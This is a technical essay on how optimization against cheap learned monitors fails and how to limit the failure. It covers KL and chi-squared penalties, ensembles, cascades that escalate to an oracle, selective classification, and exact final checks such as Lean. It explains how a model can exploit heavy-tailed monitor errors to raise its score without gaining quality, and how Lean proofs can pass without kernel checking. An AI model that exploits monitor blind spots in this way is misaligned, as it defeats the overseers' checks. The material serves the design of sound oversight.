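In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from the original model, to keep the two close. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail if the monitor's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential function. A model can then achieve an arbitrarily high average score from the monitor with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in quality.

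For example, suppose one monitor overrates an answer by more than t with probability 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and another does so with probability e⁻ᵗ, which is not. A model behaves as before, except that in a share 10/t of cases it gives an answer that the monitor overrates by more than t. This raises the average proxy score by about 10 or more. If s is the share of such answers now and q was their share before, the KL divergence is

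s ln(s/q) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − q))

| Overrated by more than | Share of such answers | KL divergence, heavy-tailed errors | KL divergence, light-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

When the monitor's errors are light-tailed, reaching the higher score requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the original model, however the model gets there. When the errors are heavy-tailed, the model can reach that score with less and less divergence by exploiting rarer and more extreme errors, so even a strong KL penalty doesn't prevent the exploitation. The extra score then comes entirely from the monitor's mistakes.

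If the monitor's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then in theory weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice. For instance, a monitor that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the kind of answer.

They also examined two open reward models. For one, Starling 7B-alpha, scores on 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. Scores on random token sequences were harder to interpret. A search for sequences with unusually high scores found none that would make the strategy in the example work. Using the best one in 1% of answers would require about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

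A monitor that outputs a probability can't have heavy-tailed errors, because its scores lie between 0 and 1. It can still overrate bad answers, and a KL penalty may not be enough to prevent a model from learning to give them. If an overrated kind of answer originally had a probability of 0.1%, the model can learn to give it every time with a KL divergence from the original model of at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

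### Stopping before the gold score falls

The most direct way to avoid a decline in the gold score is to stop optimizing near its peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They caution that this may depend on their training settings.

Developers can't use the monitor's score to decide when to stop optimizing, because it usually keeps rising after the gold score has peaked. They need oracle verdicts on the optimized answers. For best-of-N, they can take a random sample of requests, have the monitor choose among N candidates for each, and send only the chosen answers to the oracle. In the invented service, labeling 2,000 such answers costs $200, plus the cost of generating the candidates. The results give a valid bound for that model, monitor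 and N. Developers who try several values of N need the same correction as when they search for a threshold.

During reinforcement learning, the answers change with every step, so developers need to keep collecting new verdicts. Stopping early also gives up any improvement a better monitor would have made possible.

### Combining several monitors

If different monitors overrate different answers, a service can require them to agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. It combined their scores in three ways: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the scores differed. The setup resembled that of Gao and colleagues, but in some experiments 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong, to imitate disagreement among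 people.

Best-of-N selection showed no overoptimization with up to 12,500 candidates when it used the ensemble's lowest score or penalized average. Using the plain average did lead to overoptimization when some labels were wrong, because one model's very high score can outweigh the others. The ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 75% with wrong labels and up to about 30% without them.

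Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalized average as the reward reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the final gold score was much lower.

An ensemble can't correct errors that all its members share. In the best-of-N example, suppose each of five monitors overrates 0.1% of answers. If their errors were independent, all five would overrate almost none of the same answers. But if all five shared half of their errors, picking the answer with the highest minimum score from 1,000 would still select an overrated bad answer 39% of the time, compared with 63% for a single monitor.

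Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found shared errors of this kind in practice. Their ensembles of reward models worked better when the members differed from the start of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, than when they differed only in later reward-model training. But even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. As an ensemble grows, its average score converges to the true score plus any bias the members share, so optimization produces a model fitted to this biased score rather than the true one.

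Monitors trained on the same oracle's labels also share the oracle's systematic errors. Running five copies of the invented service's monitor would cost $500 a day instead of $100, still far less than the oracle. But if all five had the same limited knowledge, none could tell that a convincing reference was to an article that doesn't exist.

### Limiting how much rare answers can increase

The heavy-tailed example worked because KL divergence charges little for making a very rare answer slightly less rare. The chi-squared divergence charges much more:

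χ² = average of π(y)/π₀(y) over answers y from π, minus 1

The χ² divergence uses the ratio of the two probabilities directly instead of its logarithm. In the example, exploiting errors above 100,000 instead of errors above 100 lowers the KL divergence from 1.06 to 0.0024 but raises χ² from about 10,000 to about 10 million.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use χ² to derive a guarantee on true quality. Let r be the correlation between the proxy score and the true score on the original model's outputs. Then

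true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where each gain is in standard deviations of the corresponding score under the original model. A proxy that correlates well with the truth allows the model to move further before the guarantee disappears. The formula assumes that the optimized model never does anything the original model could not have done.

For a monitor like the one in the invented service, whose verdicts have a correlation of about 0.73 with the oracle's, the guarantee covers only small changes. Suppose training reduces the share of answers the monitor flags from 1.8% to 0.5%. If the model simply gives the flagged kinds of answer less often and changes nothing else, χ² is about 0.01. The formula then guarantees that the share of bad answers falls from 2% to 1.4% or less, and the real share would be 1.0%. If χ² is above about 0.02, the same drop in flags does not guarantee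 any improvement. Even if training eliminated every flag, the formula would guarantee an improvement only for χ² up to about 0.04.

Language models usually move much further than this during training. A model 1 nat from the original has a χ² of at least 1.7. Developers can still use χ² as a penalty, but they then have to rely on experiments to show that it works.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and χ² penalties in five environments. In the language model environment, the original model had a true score of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. Training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and with a χ² penalty to 16.94. The KL results varied by about 0.27 between runs, so the difference between the two penalties could be due to chance. In a simulation of pandemic policy, a KL penalty gave the best result.

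The choice of what to penalize mattered more in some environments than in others. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a model could give slightly less insulin at each step, which hardly changed any single decision but eventually moved blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in single decisions did not improve on the original policy, while penalizing changes in the situations the model reached, including the patient's blood sugar, worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, but they can differ greatly for an AI agent that takes many steps.

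These comparisons show each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers chose by looking at the true score. A developer tuning a penalty this way needs oracle verdicts for every setting.

### Choosing cautiously among candidates

Best-of-N always delivers the answer with the highest score, even if the monitor is least reliable there. Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, which applies a χ² penalty without any training:

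1. Draw N candidates and score each one.
2. Give each candidate a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if this is negative. β sets the degree of caution, and λ makes the average weight equal to 1.
3. Go through a list of candidates in random order and deliver each with a probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first one delivered.

This rule can multiply an answer's original probability by at most roughly the highest possible weight. In the example where the monitor greatly overrates 0.1% of answers, a highest weight of 20 would limit them to about 2% of delivered answers, however many candidates the model wrote. Best-of-N with 5,000 candidates would deliver one of them 99% of the time. A larger β lowers the highest weight but also makes the rule choose good answers less often.

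Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee for this rule doesn't get worse as N increases. With the best β, the loss is at most about √(C · ε²), and no method using the same information can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. But the best β depends on C and ε, which developers usually don't know.

In experiments, the cautious rule helped most with a weak reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the weakest reward model chose the best of 8,192 answers from the language model Phi-3-Mini, accuracy was 5.6% lower than with a single answer. With the cautious rule, it was 0.9% higher. The cautious rule had the higher average in eight of twelve combinations of task and reward model, but many differences were within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model on GSM8K, ordinary best-of-N did slightly better.

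The comparison also favors the cautious rule, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192. A smaller N might have prevented much of the damage. They suspect that best-of-N is already close to optimal on tasks where answers are either right or wrong, and expect the cautious rule to have a larger advantage where quality varies more, as with written proofs, but they have not tested this.

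## Sending uncertain cases back to the oracle

A monitor can classify only the answers with very low or very high scores and leave the rest to the oracle. Sending an answer to the oracle because of its score is called *escalation*, and a system that runs a cheap check first and a more expensive one only when needed is called a *cascade*. The combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which Flash classified only 8% of prompts, was a cascade.

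### Two thresholds

A cascade with one monitor and one oracle needs two thresholds. The service delivers answers that score below the lower threshold, withholds those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the oracle.

The best thresholds depend on what errors cost. Suppose the score p is the true probability that an answer is bad. On average, delivering the answer costs p × the cost of a miss, and withholding it costs (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. The oracle is worth paying for when even the cheaper of these costs more than a check:

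min(p × cost of a miss, (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm) > price of the oracle

Sending uncertain cases back to the oracle applies a rule from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form, in which a classifier should decline to decide when its smallest expected loss exceeds the loss from declining.

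Suppose a miss costs the invented service $20, a false alarm costs $1, and the oracle costs $0.10 as before. Delivering an answer has an expected cost of 20p dollars, which is more than the cost of checking it if p is above 0.5%. Withholding it has an expected cost of 1 − p dollars, which is more than the cost of checking it if p is below 90%. The service should therefore escalate every answer with p between 0.5% and 90%. Without an oracle, it would withhold every answer with p above about 4.8%. At that threshold, delivering and withholding each have an expected cost of about $0.95, so escalation would never save money if the oracle cost more than that.

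With these costs, using the monitor alone is more expensive than checking everything. Its 6,000 misses and 4,000 false alarms cost $124,000 a day, while checking everything costs $100,000. On average, 0.61% of the answers it passes are bad, which is above the lower threshold. A cascade saves money only if the scores can separate out a large group of answers with a bad rate below that threshold.

The rule also assumes that the oracle is always right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves a version for two imperfect models. When all errors count equally, a cascade should use the second model only if its chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the penalty for using the second model.

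The oracle's errors can change the thresholds a lot. If the service's oracle missed a random 20% of bad answers, escalating an answer would cost $0.10 plus 0.2 × 20p on average. The lower threshold would rise from 0.5% to 0.6%, but the upper one would fall from 90% to 18%. Above 18%, withholding the answer would cost less on average than escalating it, because the oracle might release a bad answer.

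### What escalation restores

The table shows the service's daily results for two escalation budgets, with no escalation and full checking for comparison. It assumes the oracle is always right.

| Answers sent to the oracle | Price of the checks | Bad answers delivered | Good answers withheld | Total cost, including errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 6,000 | 4,000 | $124,100 |
| The 18,000 flagged answers | $1,800 | 6,000 | 0 | $121,900 |
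| The 100,000 highest-scoring answers | $10,000 | 2,000 (assumed) | 0 | $50,100 |
| All, without a monitor | $100,000 | 0 | 0 | $100,000 |

The third row assumes that the 100,000 highest-scoring answers include 18,000 of the 20,000 bad ones. This 90% catch rate is invented, and a real service would have to measure its own.

When every flag goes to the oracle, the only false alarms left are good answers that the oracle also rejects. If the oracle wrongly rejected 1% of good answers, the service would still withhold 40 of the 4,000 good answers that the monitor flagged. But the number of misses doesn't fall, because the oracle never checks the bad answers that the monitor scored as safe.

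The larger budget helps only to the extent that the scores rank the unflagged answers correctly. In the third row, the extra 82,000 checks find 4,000 bad answers. If the scores of unflagged answers were unrelated to whether those answers were bad, the same checks would find about 500, and the total cost would be about $120,000.

Escalation can also undo the monitor's correct decisions. If the oracle missed 20% of bad answers, sending it every flagged answer would release 2,800 bad answers that the monitor alone would have withheld.

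Franc and colleagues prove that a system that can decline only a fixed share of cases should decline those with the highest expected loss, which are not necessarily the most suspicious answers. At the service's costs, the expected loss is highest where p is about 4.8%. Checking a flagged answer saves $0.22 on average by avoiding false alarms, while checking one of the next 82,000 answers saves $0.98 on average by avoiding misses. If the service can afford only 18,000 checks, it should therefore withhold the flagged answers unchecked and check answers from the next group instead. If bad answers are spread evenly through that group, the total cost is about $108,300, compared with $121,900 for checking the flagged answers.

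If the oracle is accurate, the cascade misses a bad answer only when the monitor scores that answer below the lower threshold. Developers can therefore bound the cascade's miss rate with a calibration set, just as they would for a monitor alone. Lowering the threshold to catch more bad answers adds oracle checks instead of false alarms.

### Bounding the error on the cases a model decides

In *selective classification*, a model decides only the cases it is confident about. Its *coverage* is the share of cases it decides, and its *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases.

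*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a method for keeping this error rate below a chosen limit. The method sorts labeled examples by the model's confidence, then uses binary search to look for the lowest confidence threshold that meets the limit. At each threshold it tries, it computes an exact binomial upper bound on the error rate of the examples above that threshold. With 25,000 examples, the Bonferroni correction has to cover only the 15 thresholds that the binary search tries.

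They tested this on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's top five guesses. They could guarantee with 99.9% confidence an error rate of at most 2% on almost 60% of the images. Lowering the error limit to 1% reduced that share to 38%, and raising it to 5% increased the share to 89%.

This method's guarantee holds for any score, whereas the cost rule needs scores that are true probabilities. But if the score ranks cases badly, the model will have few cases to decide.

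A limit on selective risk constrains only the average error, so it still allows a monitor to miss many of the bad items when they are rare. Geifman and El-Yaniv left separate limits on misses and false alarms to later work.

### Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, extend selective classification to a cascade of language models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. The user chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and a tolerated chance δ of missing it. The procedure has three steps:

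1. Collect human preferences for a calibration set, which contained 500 comparisons in the main experiments.
2. Start with the cheapest judge and a very high confidence threshold. Lower the threshold by fixed-sequence testing for as long as an exact upper limit on the judge's disagreement with people meets the target.
3. Take the comparisons on which this judge was not confident enough, and use only those to set the next judge's threshold in the same way.

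With three judges, each gets a third of δ. The cascade's overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it meets the target if each judge's rate does. If the last judge isn't confident either, the cascade gives no verdict.

The researchers used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, in that order, with δ at 10%. They repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data:

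| Comparisons | Target agreement | Coverage | Share of verdicts from GPT-4-turbo | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of online posts | 90% | 55.7% | 43.5% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 17.5% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J, a benchmark for judges | 80% | 42.6% | 28.9% | 90.2% |

When GPT-4-turbo judged every Chatbot Arena comparison, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. The cascade reached 85% by leaving more than a third of the comparisons undecided.

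The savings depend on the number of prompts per judge and the target. In the table's Chatbot Arena result, each judge answered five differently worded prompts per comparison, which cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every comparison. With one prompt per judge, the cascade cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage was only slightly lower, at 60.9%. For a target of 80%, it covered 77.6% of comparisons at about a fifth of GPT-4-turbo's cost. These figures exclude paying people to judge the remaining comparisons, which could easily cost more than the models.

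This limit, like others from a calibration set, can fail when the inputs change. Jung and colleagues tried one such change by calibrating the cascade on answers from some chatbots and testing it on answers from others. The cascade still met each target in at least 90% of the splits, but at a target of 90% it decided only 31.8% of comparisons.

The invented service would need many more than 500 labels because its bad answers are rare. If none of 500 passed answers were bad, the rule of three would only put the share of bad answers among those passed below 0.6%, which is about what the share would be without escalation.

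### Why raw confidence often fails

A language model's confidence is often much higher than its accuracy. When Jung and colleagues accepted GPT-4-turbo's verdicts on Chatbot Arena whenever its confidence was at least 85%, they accepted 95.2% of the verdicts, but agreement with people reached 85% in only 0.1% of the data splits.

When language models judged chatbot answers from the AlpacaEval dataset, each judge's confidence was taken to be the probability it gave to its own verdict. The average gap between that confidence and the judge's actual agreement with people was 22 percentage points for GPT-4-turbo and 37 for Mistral-7B. Mistral's confidence was also slightly worse than a coin toss at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones (AUC 0.46).

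The researchers instead showed the judge examples of five people's past choices, one person at a time, and averaged the five resulting probabilities. This reduced the gap to about 10 points for GPT-4-turbo and 8 for Mistral. When they replaced the choices in the examples with random ones, GPT-4-turbo's gap was still only 11 points. Most of the improvement may therefore come from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating particular people.

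Training can also improve confidence scores. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rate pairs of solutions from 0 to 10. Before training, it rated nearly everything highly. After training with a reward that heavily penalized confident mistakes, its ratings of correct and incorrect solutions were much further apart. The researchers could then generate extra solutions only when the model judged both existing ones to be wrong.

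But to keep training stable, they converted the ratings to probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 before calculating the reward. A solution with a 91% chance of being right and one with a 99.9% chance should therefore both get a 10. The hypothetical service couldn't use such ratings, because it has to distinguish answers with a 0.5% chance of being bad from those with a 5% chance.

The cost rule's thresholds are in the wrong places if the monitor's probabilities are wrong. If the monitor scores answers at 0.4% when 2% of them are bad, the service delivers them at an expected cost of $0.40 each instead of checking them for $0.10. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method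 that chooses two thresholds by minimizing the total cost directly. Developers can try pairs of thresholds on labeled answers, keep the pair with the lowest total cost, and then measure its error rates on labeled answers that weren't used to choose it.

Even accurate confidence scores can lead to wasteful escalation, because they don't measure whether the second model will do better than the first. Jitkrittum and colleagues found three situations where this matters: the second model is a specialist that is good at only some inputs, the labels are so noisy that neither model can predict them, or the inputs have changed since training, so that the first model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy. In all three, they got better results by training a small additional model to estimate how much the second model would help.

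The problem with noisy labels also affects panels of experts. People agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on the comparisons that Jung and colleagues' cascade left undecided, and 90.2% of the time on those it decided. Some of the undecided cases were therefore matters of taste, which another opinion would not settle.

### Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measures how many errors get through a cascade of language models. A small model solved mathematics problems, and another model judged each solution, seeing the reasoning but not the correct answer. If the judge accepted the solution, the cascade delivered it. Otherwise, a stronger model wrote a replacement. The researchers used the correct answers only to count the judge's misses, which they call its blind spot.

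When GPT-4o mini judged answers to school mathematics problems, its miss rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) rose with the size of the answering model. It was 12% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% for one with 14 billion, though the results for 7, 14 and 32 billion were too close to rank. The researchers think larger models make subtler mistakes. Larger models also make fewer mistakes, so a higher miss rate doesn't necessarily mean that more wrong answers reach users.

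Stronger judges accepted far fewer wrong answers. On harder problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 escalated 46% of all answers, though only 39% were wrong. The researchers conclude that eliminating the missed errors also eliminates the cascade's savings.

Most of that 46% was unavoidable, because even a perfect judge would have escalated 39%. The figures imply that GPT-4.1 rejected about 15% of the correct answers and that about four in five of its escalations were justified. If only 2% of answers were bad, as in the invented service, a judge with the same error rates would escalate about 16% of answers, and only about one in nine of those would be bad. Running the judge adds to the cost, since it has to read every answer.

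The researchers then trained the answering model on the replacements for its rejected answers, hoping it would make fewer mistakes and need fewer escalations. The model got worse with all three of the stronger models they used as teachers. With repeated training, its output format broke down and its error rate rose to 100%.

The judge's own measurements did not show this decline. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter answering model and GPT-4o mini as the judge, the measured error rate of the delivered answers stayed near 3%. The true rate varied between 14% and 32%, compared with about 13% when the answering model was not trained. The judge had already accepted the wrong answers that got through, so using it again to measure errors could not expose them. Likewise, if the invented service reran its monitor on the answers it had delivered, it would find no errors, although 6,000 of those answers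 were bad.

Rajput and colleagues explain the blindness with a simple formula:

delivered error = (answering model's error rate × judge's miss rate) + errors in the replacements

Training on rejected answers directly corrects only the mistakes the judge detects, and the mistakes it accepts decrease only if the training happens to help with them too. In a simulation with a simple classifier, the delivered error started at 33% and leveled off at about 25% after eight rounds, while the measured error stayed near 5%. With a perfect judge, the delivered error fell to zero. Using four judges with different blind spots, any of which could reject an answer, lowered the final error to 14% but required four times as many judgments.

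The researchers ran each training experiment only once, so another run could turn out differently, although the gap between 3% and at least 14% is probably too large to be chance. The comparisons of model sizes and judges involved no training, but each miss rate is based on only about 70 to 170 wrong answers. The leveling off appeared only in the simulation, which assumed a fixed set of inputs on which the judge accepts everything. All the real problems were mathematical. The judges were general language models following a prompt, and a monitor trained on an oracle's verdicts could have smaller or different blind spots.

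The researchers recommend regularly checking a small sample against correct answers obtained without the judge. Random checks of passed answers can do this.

### Learning when to ask

A monitor can also learn from the answers it escalates, so that it needs the oracle less often. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a strict version of this. For each input, the learner must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know" and receive the correct label. The probability of making even one wrong prediction must stay below δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must also have a fixed limit, even if an adversary chooses the inputs.

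If the correct rule is one of N known candidates and the labels contain no errors, the learner can keep every candidate that fits the labels, as in Balcan and colleagues' method, and ask the oracle whenever those candidates disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate, so the learner asks at most N − 1 times.

For example, suppose one of a bar's ten regulars starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is there to stop him. There are 1,024 possible groups of regulars, but only 90 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner can therefore predict fights without ever being wrong by asking at most 89 questions.

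With a million candidate rules, the invented service would need at most 999,999 oracle checks, about as many as it would make in one day if it checked everything. After that, it would never need the oracle again. But neural networks can represent far too many rules for this to work.

It can be much harder for a learner to avoid all mistakes than to make only a few. Suppose an answer is bad only if it has every feature on some unknown list, drawn from 100 possible features. A learner that may guess can find the list with at most 101 mistakes, but one that must never guess wrong can need on the order of 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, questions. Random errors in the labels also increase the number of questions needed. For a linear formula with d weights, a learner needs at most d questions if the labels are exact, while the known bound for noisy labels grows roughly as d³.

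*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies decisions where a single error could be irreparable. At each step, an agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. *Regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The aim is for both regret and the share of steps with a question to approach zero as the number of steps T grows.

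In general, an agent can't reliably avoid catastrophe if the share of steps on which it asks the mentor a question approaches zero. To show this, the researchers divide the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't use the mentor's advice in one section to learn about the others. The agent never asks about most sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over many steps these risks make catastrophe nearly certain, even if the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

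This requires three assumptions. First, when the agent copies what the mentor did on an earlier input, the added risk must be at most proportional to the distance between the two inputs. Second, the mentor's rule must belong to a known class simple enough to learn from examples arriving one at a time. Third, the mentor must be safe, because the theorem only compares the agent with the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step would almost certainly cause one within a million steps, so matching it would not make the agent safe.

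Under these assumptions, the researchers' algorithm follows whichever candidate rules have best fitted the mentor's advice. It queries the mentor when the current input is too far from every earlier input on which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. It also queries at random, regardless of the input, and these random queries make up the largest term in the theorem's bound on the number of queries.

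That limit grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. For a year of the invented service's traffic, or 365 million answers, the limit is 4% of answers for one dimension, 63% for ten and 95% for a hundred, ignoring constants and logarithms. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so the savings the theorem guarantees the service are close to zero.

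The similarity assumption also suits fabricated references poorly, because changing one digit of a year can turn a genuine reference into a false one. The monitor would need to represent references so that such pairs are far apart.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change the situations they face later. Such an agent must avoid disaster and do its job well. Under similar assumptions, its average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. Progress is again slow when inputs have many dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the agent's average shortfall takes about 4 million times as many steps.

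## Designs in which an exact check has the last word

A cascade that delivers low-scoring answers unchecked also delivers the bad answers its monitor missed. Some other designs rely heavily on a learned model but keep an exact guarantee by following the *last-word principle*: a guarantee holds in full if an exact procedure decides every case the guarantee covers. The learned model can then change only the resources the system uses or how many cases it settles (its coverage).

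Developers can test a design by asking whether its guarantee would hold with the worst possible learned model. If a service sends every flagged answer to an oracle that is always right, false alarms by the monitor can't make it withhold a good answer, even if the monitor flags only good answers. The design has no such guarantee against misses, because a monitor that flagged nothing would let every bad answer through.

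### Searching for formal proofs

A program searching for a formal proof cannot try every possible next step, so developers use a learned model to choose among them. In *VERITAS* (2026), a component called the Critic scores each partial proof from 0 to 1, and the system uses the scores to choose which one to try to complete next. Lean checks every attempt. If Lean rejects one, the system replaces the step at the first error with a fixed set of automatic proof methods and has Lean check the result. It also keeps the steps that Lean confirmed before the error as a new starting point. A candidate counts as a solution only if Lean accepts the whole proof.

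Suppose one of 1,000 candidate proofs is valid. Lean would reject any of the other 999 however the Critic ranked them, so the ranking affects only how many candidates Lean has to check. Lean checks one if the Critic ranks the valid proof first, about 500 on average if the order is random, and all 1,000 if the Critic ranks it last.

Bad scores can still keep the system from proving a theorem. If it can run only 100 checks, checking candidates in random order finds the valid proof 10% of the time. VERITAS also drops partial proofs that the Critic scores as hopeless, and some of those might have led to a proof. A failed search therefore isn't evidence that the theorem is false.

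Because Lean catches mistakes, developers can train the scoring model on rough labels. *Compile to Compress* (2026) compares states from the same search and labels the later one as better because it is closer to a verified proof. The later state won't always be better, but a wrong label only sends the search in a less useful direction.

An exact check's guarantee also survives optimization, unlike a learned monitor's error bound. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to formal proofs. If Lean checks every final proof, the model can succeed only by proving the formal statement or by exploiting a bug in the checking.

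For this reason, the final check shouldn't depend on anything the model can influence. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a search in which a Lean server compiles each attempt and checks that it contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. But a file can pass this test without a valid proof. For example, the Lean Language Reference mentions a debugging option that skips the kernel's check. The paper's full title accordingly refers to a need to audit proofs at the kernel level.

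After the fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026, some people suggested restricting the Lean features that had made it possible. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker can bypass such restrictions by writing Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad input by itself. A second checker would not necessarily have caught the disproof. It also got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed.

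The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a very large example of this principle. Breitner describes the proof as written by AI, but its validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. The Lean and Mathlib communities exported it as plain data before checking it, so malicious code hidden in its 17 million lines could not have affected the result. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that adds its conclusion as an assumption.

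The checkers included con-leche, the formally verified kernel, and con-ron, a translation of it into Rust. The two use different compilers, which de Moura considers very unlikely to have the same bug.

### Speculative decoding

A language model normally writes one token at a time, and each token requires a full pass through the model. In *speculative decoding*, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, which is faster. Leviathan and colleagues describe the method in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) and prove that the output has exactly the same distribution as the large model's.

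Let q(y) be the probability that the small model gives to token y, and p(y) the probability that the large model gives to it. For each position:

1. The small model draws a token y from q.
2. The system accepts it with probability min(1, p(y)/q(y)).
3. If the system rejects it, it draws a replacement, choosing each token with probability proportional to max(0, p − q).

Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no". The small model says "yes" 80% of the time, while the large model would say it 50% of the time:

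| Token | Small model | Large model | Output from accepted proposals | Output from replacements | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| no | 20% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The small model proposes "yes" too often, so the system accepts it with probability 50/80. It therefore accepts a "yes" in 50% of all cases and rejects one in 30%. It accepts every "no", which covers the other 20%. Only "no" has a higher probability under the large model than under the small one, so the system replaces every rejected "yes" with "no", bringing the total for "no" to 20% + 30% = 50%.

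The same holds for any number of tokens. Accepted proposals produce token y with probability min(p(y), q(y)), and replacements supply the rest of p(y). *LoopSpec* (2026) notes that this works for any valid distribution q. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends the proof from single tokens to whole texts.

According to *Lossless but Not Free* (2026), if the large model always picks its most likely token, the system accepts a proposed token only if it matches the large model's choice, and otherwise outputs that choice.

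A worse small model makes the system slower but doesn't change what it writes. In the example, the system accepts 70% of proposals. If that rate holds at every position and the small model proposes four tokens at a time, one pass of the large model produces 1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ ≈ 2.8 tokens on average. The first 1 is the token that the large model always adds, either to replace a rejected proposal or to follow four accepted ones. If the small model proposed "yes" 99% of the time, the acceptance rate would fall to 51% and each pass would produce about 2.0 tokens on average, but the output would still be half "yes" and half "no".

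The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The large model may compute slightly different probabilities when it checks several tokens together than when it writes them one by one. *FACT* (2026) therefore treats agreement in practice as something researchers have to test separately.

The guarantee is also only that the faster system behaves like the large model. If the large model fabricates a reference in 2% of its answers, the faster system will too.

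Monitors can't use speculative decoding to check their own verdicts. As Rajput and colleagues explain, speculative decoding compares a token with probabilities that the large model computes directly, while a judge has to infer whether an answer is right and can accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Speculative decoding could speed up an oracle that is itself a language model, without changing how often it gives each verdict. But the large model would still have to process every answer, which would take far more compute than running a small monitor.

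### Learned Bloom filters

A *Bloom filter* is a compact record of a set of items, called *keys*. It is a long row of bits, all 0 at first. For each key, several fixed formulas pick seemingly random positions in the row, and the filter sets the bits there to 1. To look up an item, the filter checks the bits at the positions the same formulas pick for it. If any bit is 0, the item is not a key. If all are 1, it probably is, but other keys may have set those bits.

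A Bloom filter never reports a stored key as absent, but it sometimes reports an absent item as present. To keep this false positive rate at ε, the filter needs about log₂(1/ε)/ln 2 bits per stored key, or 9.6 bits for a rate of 1%.

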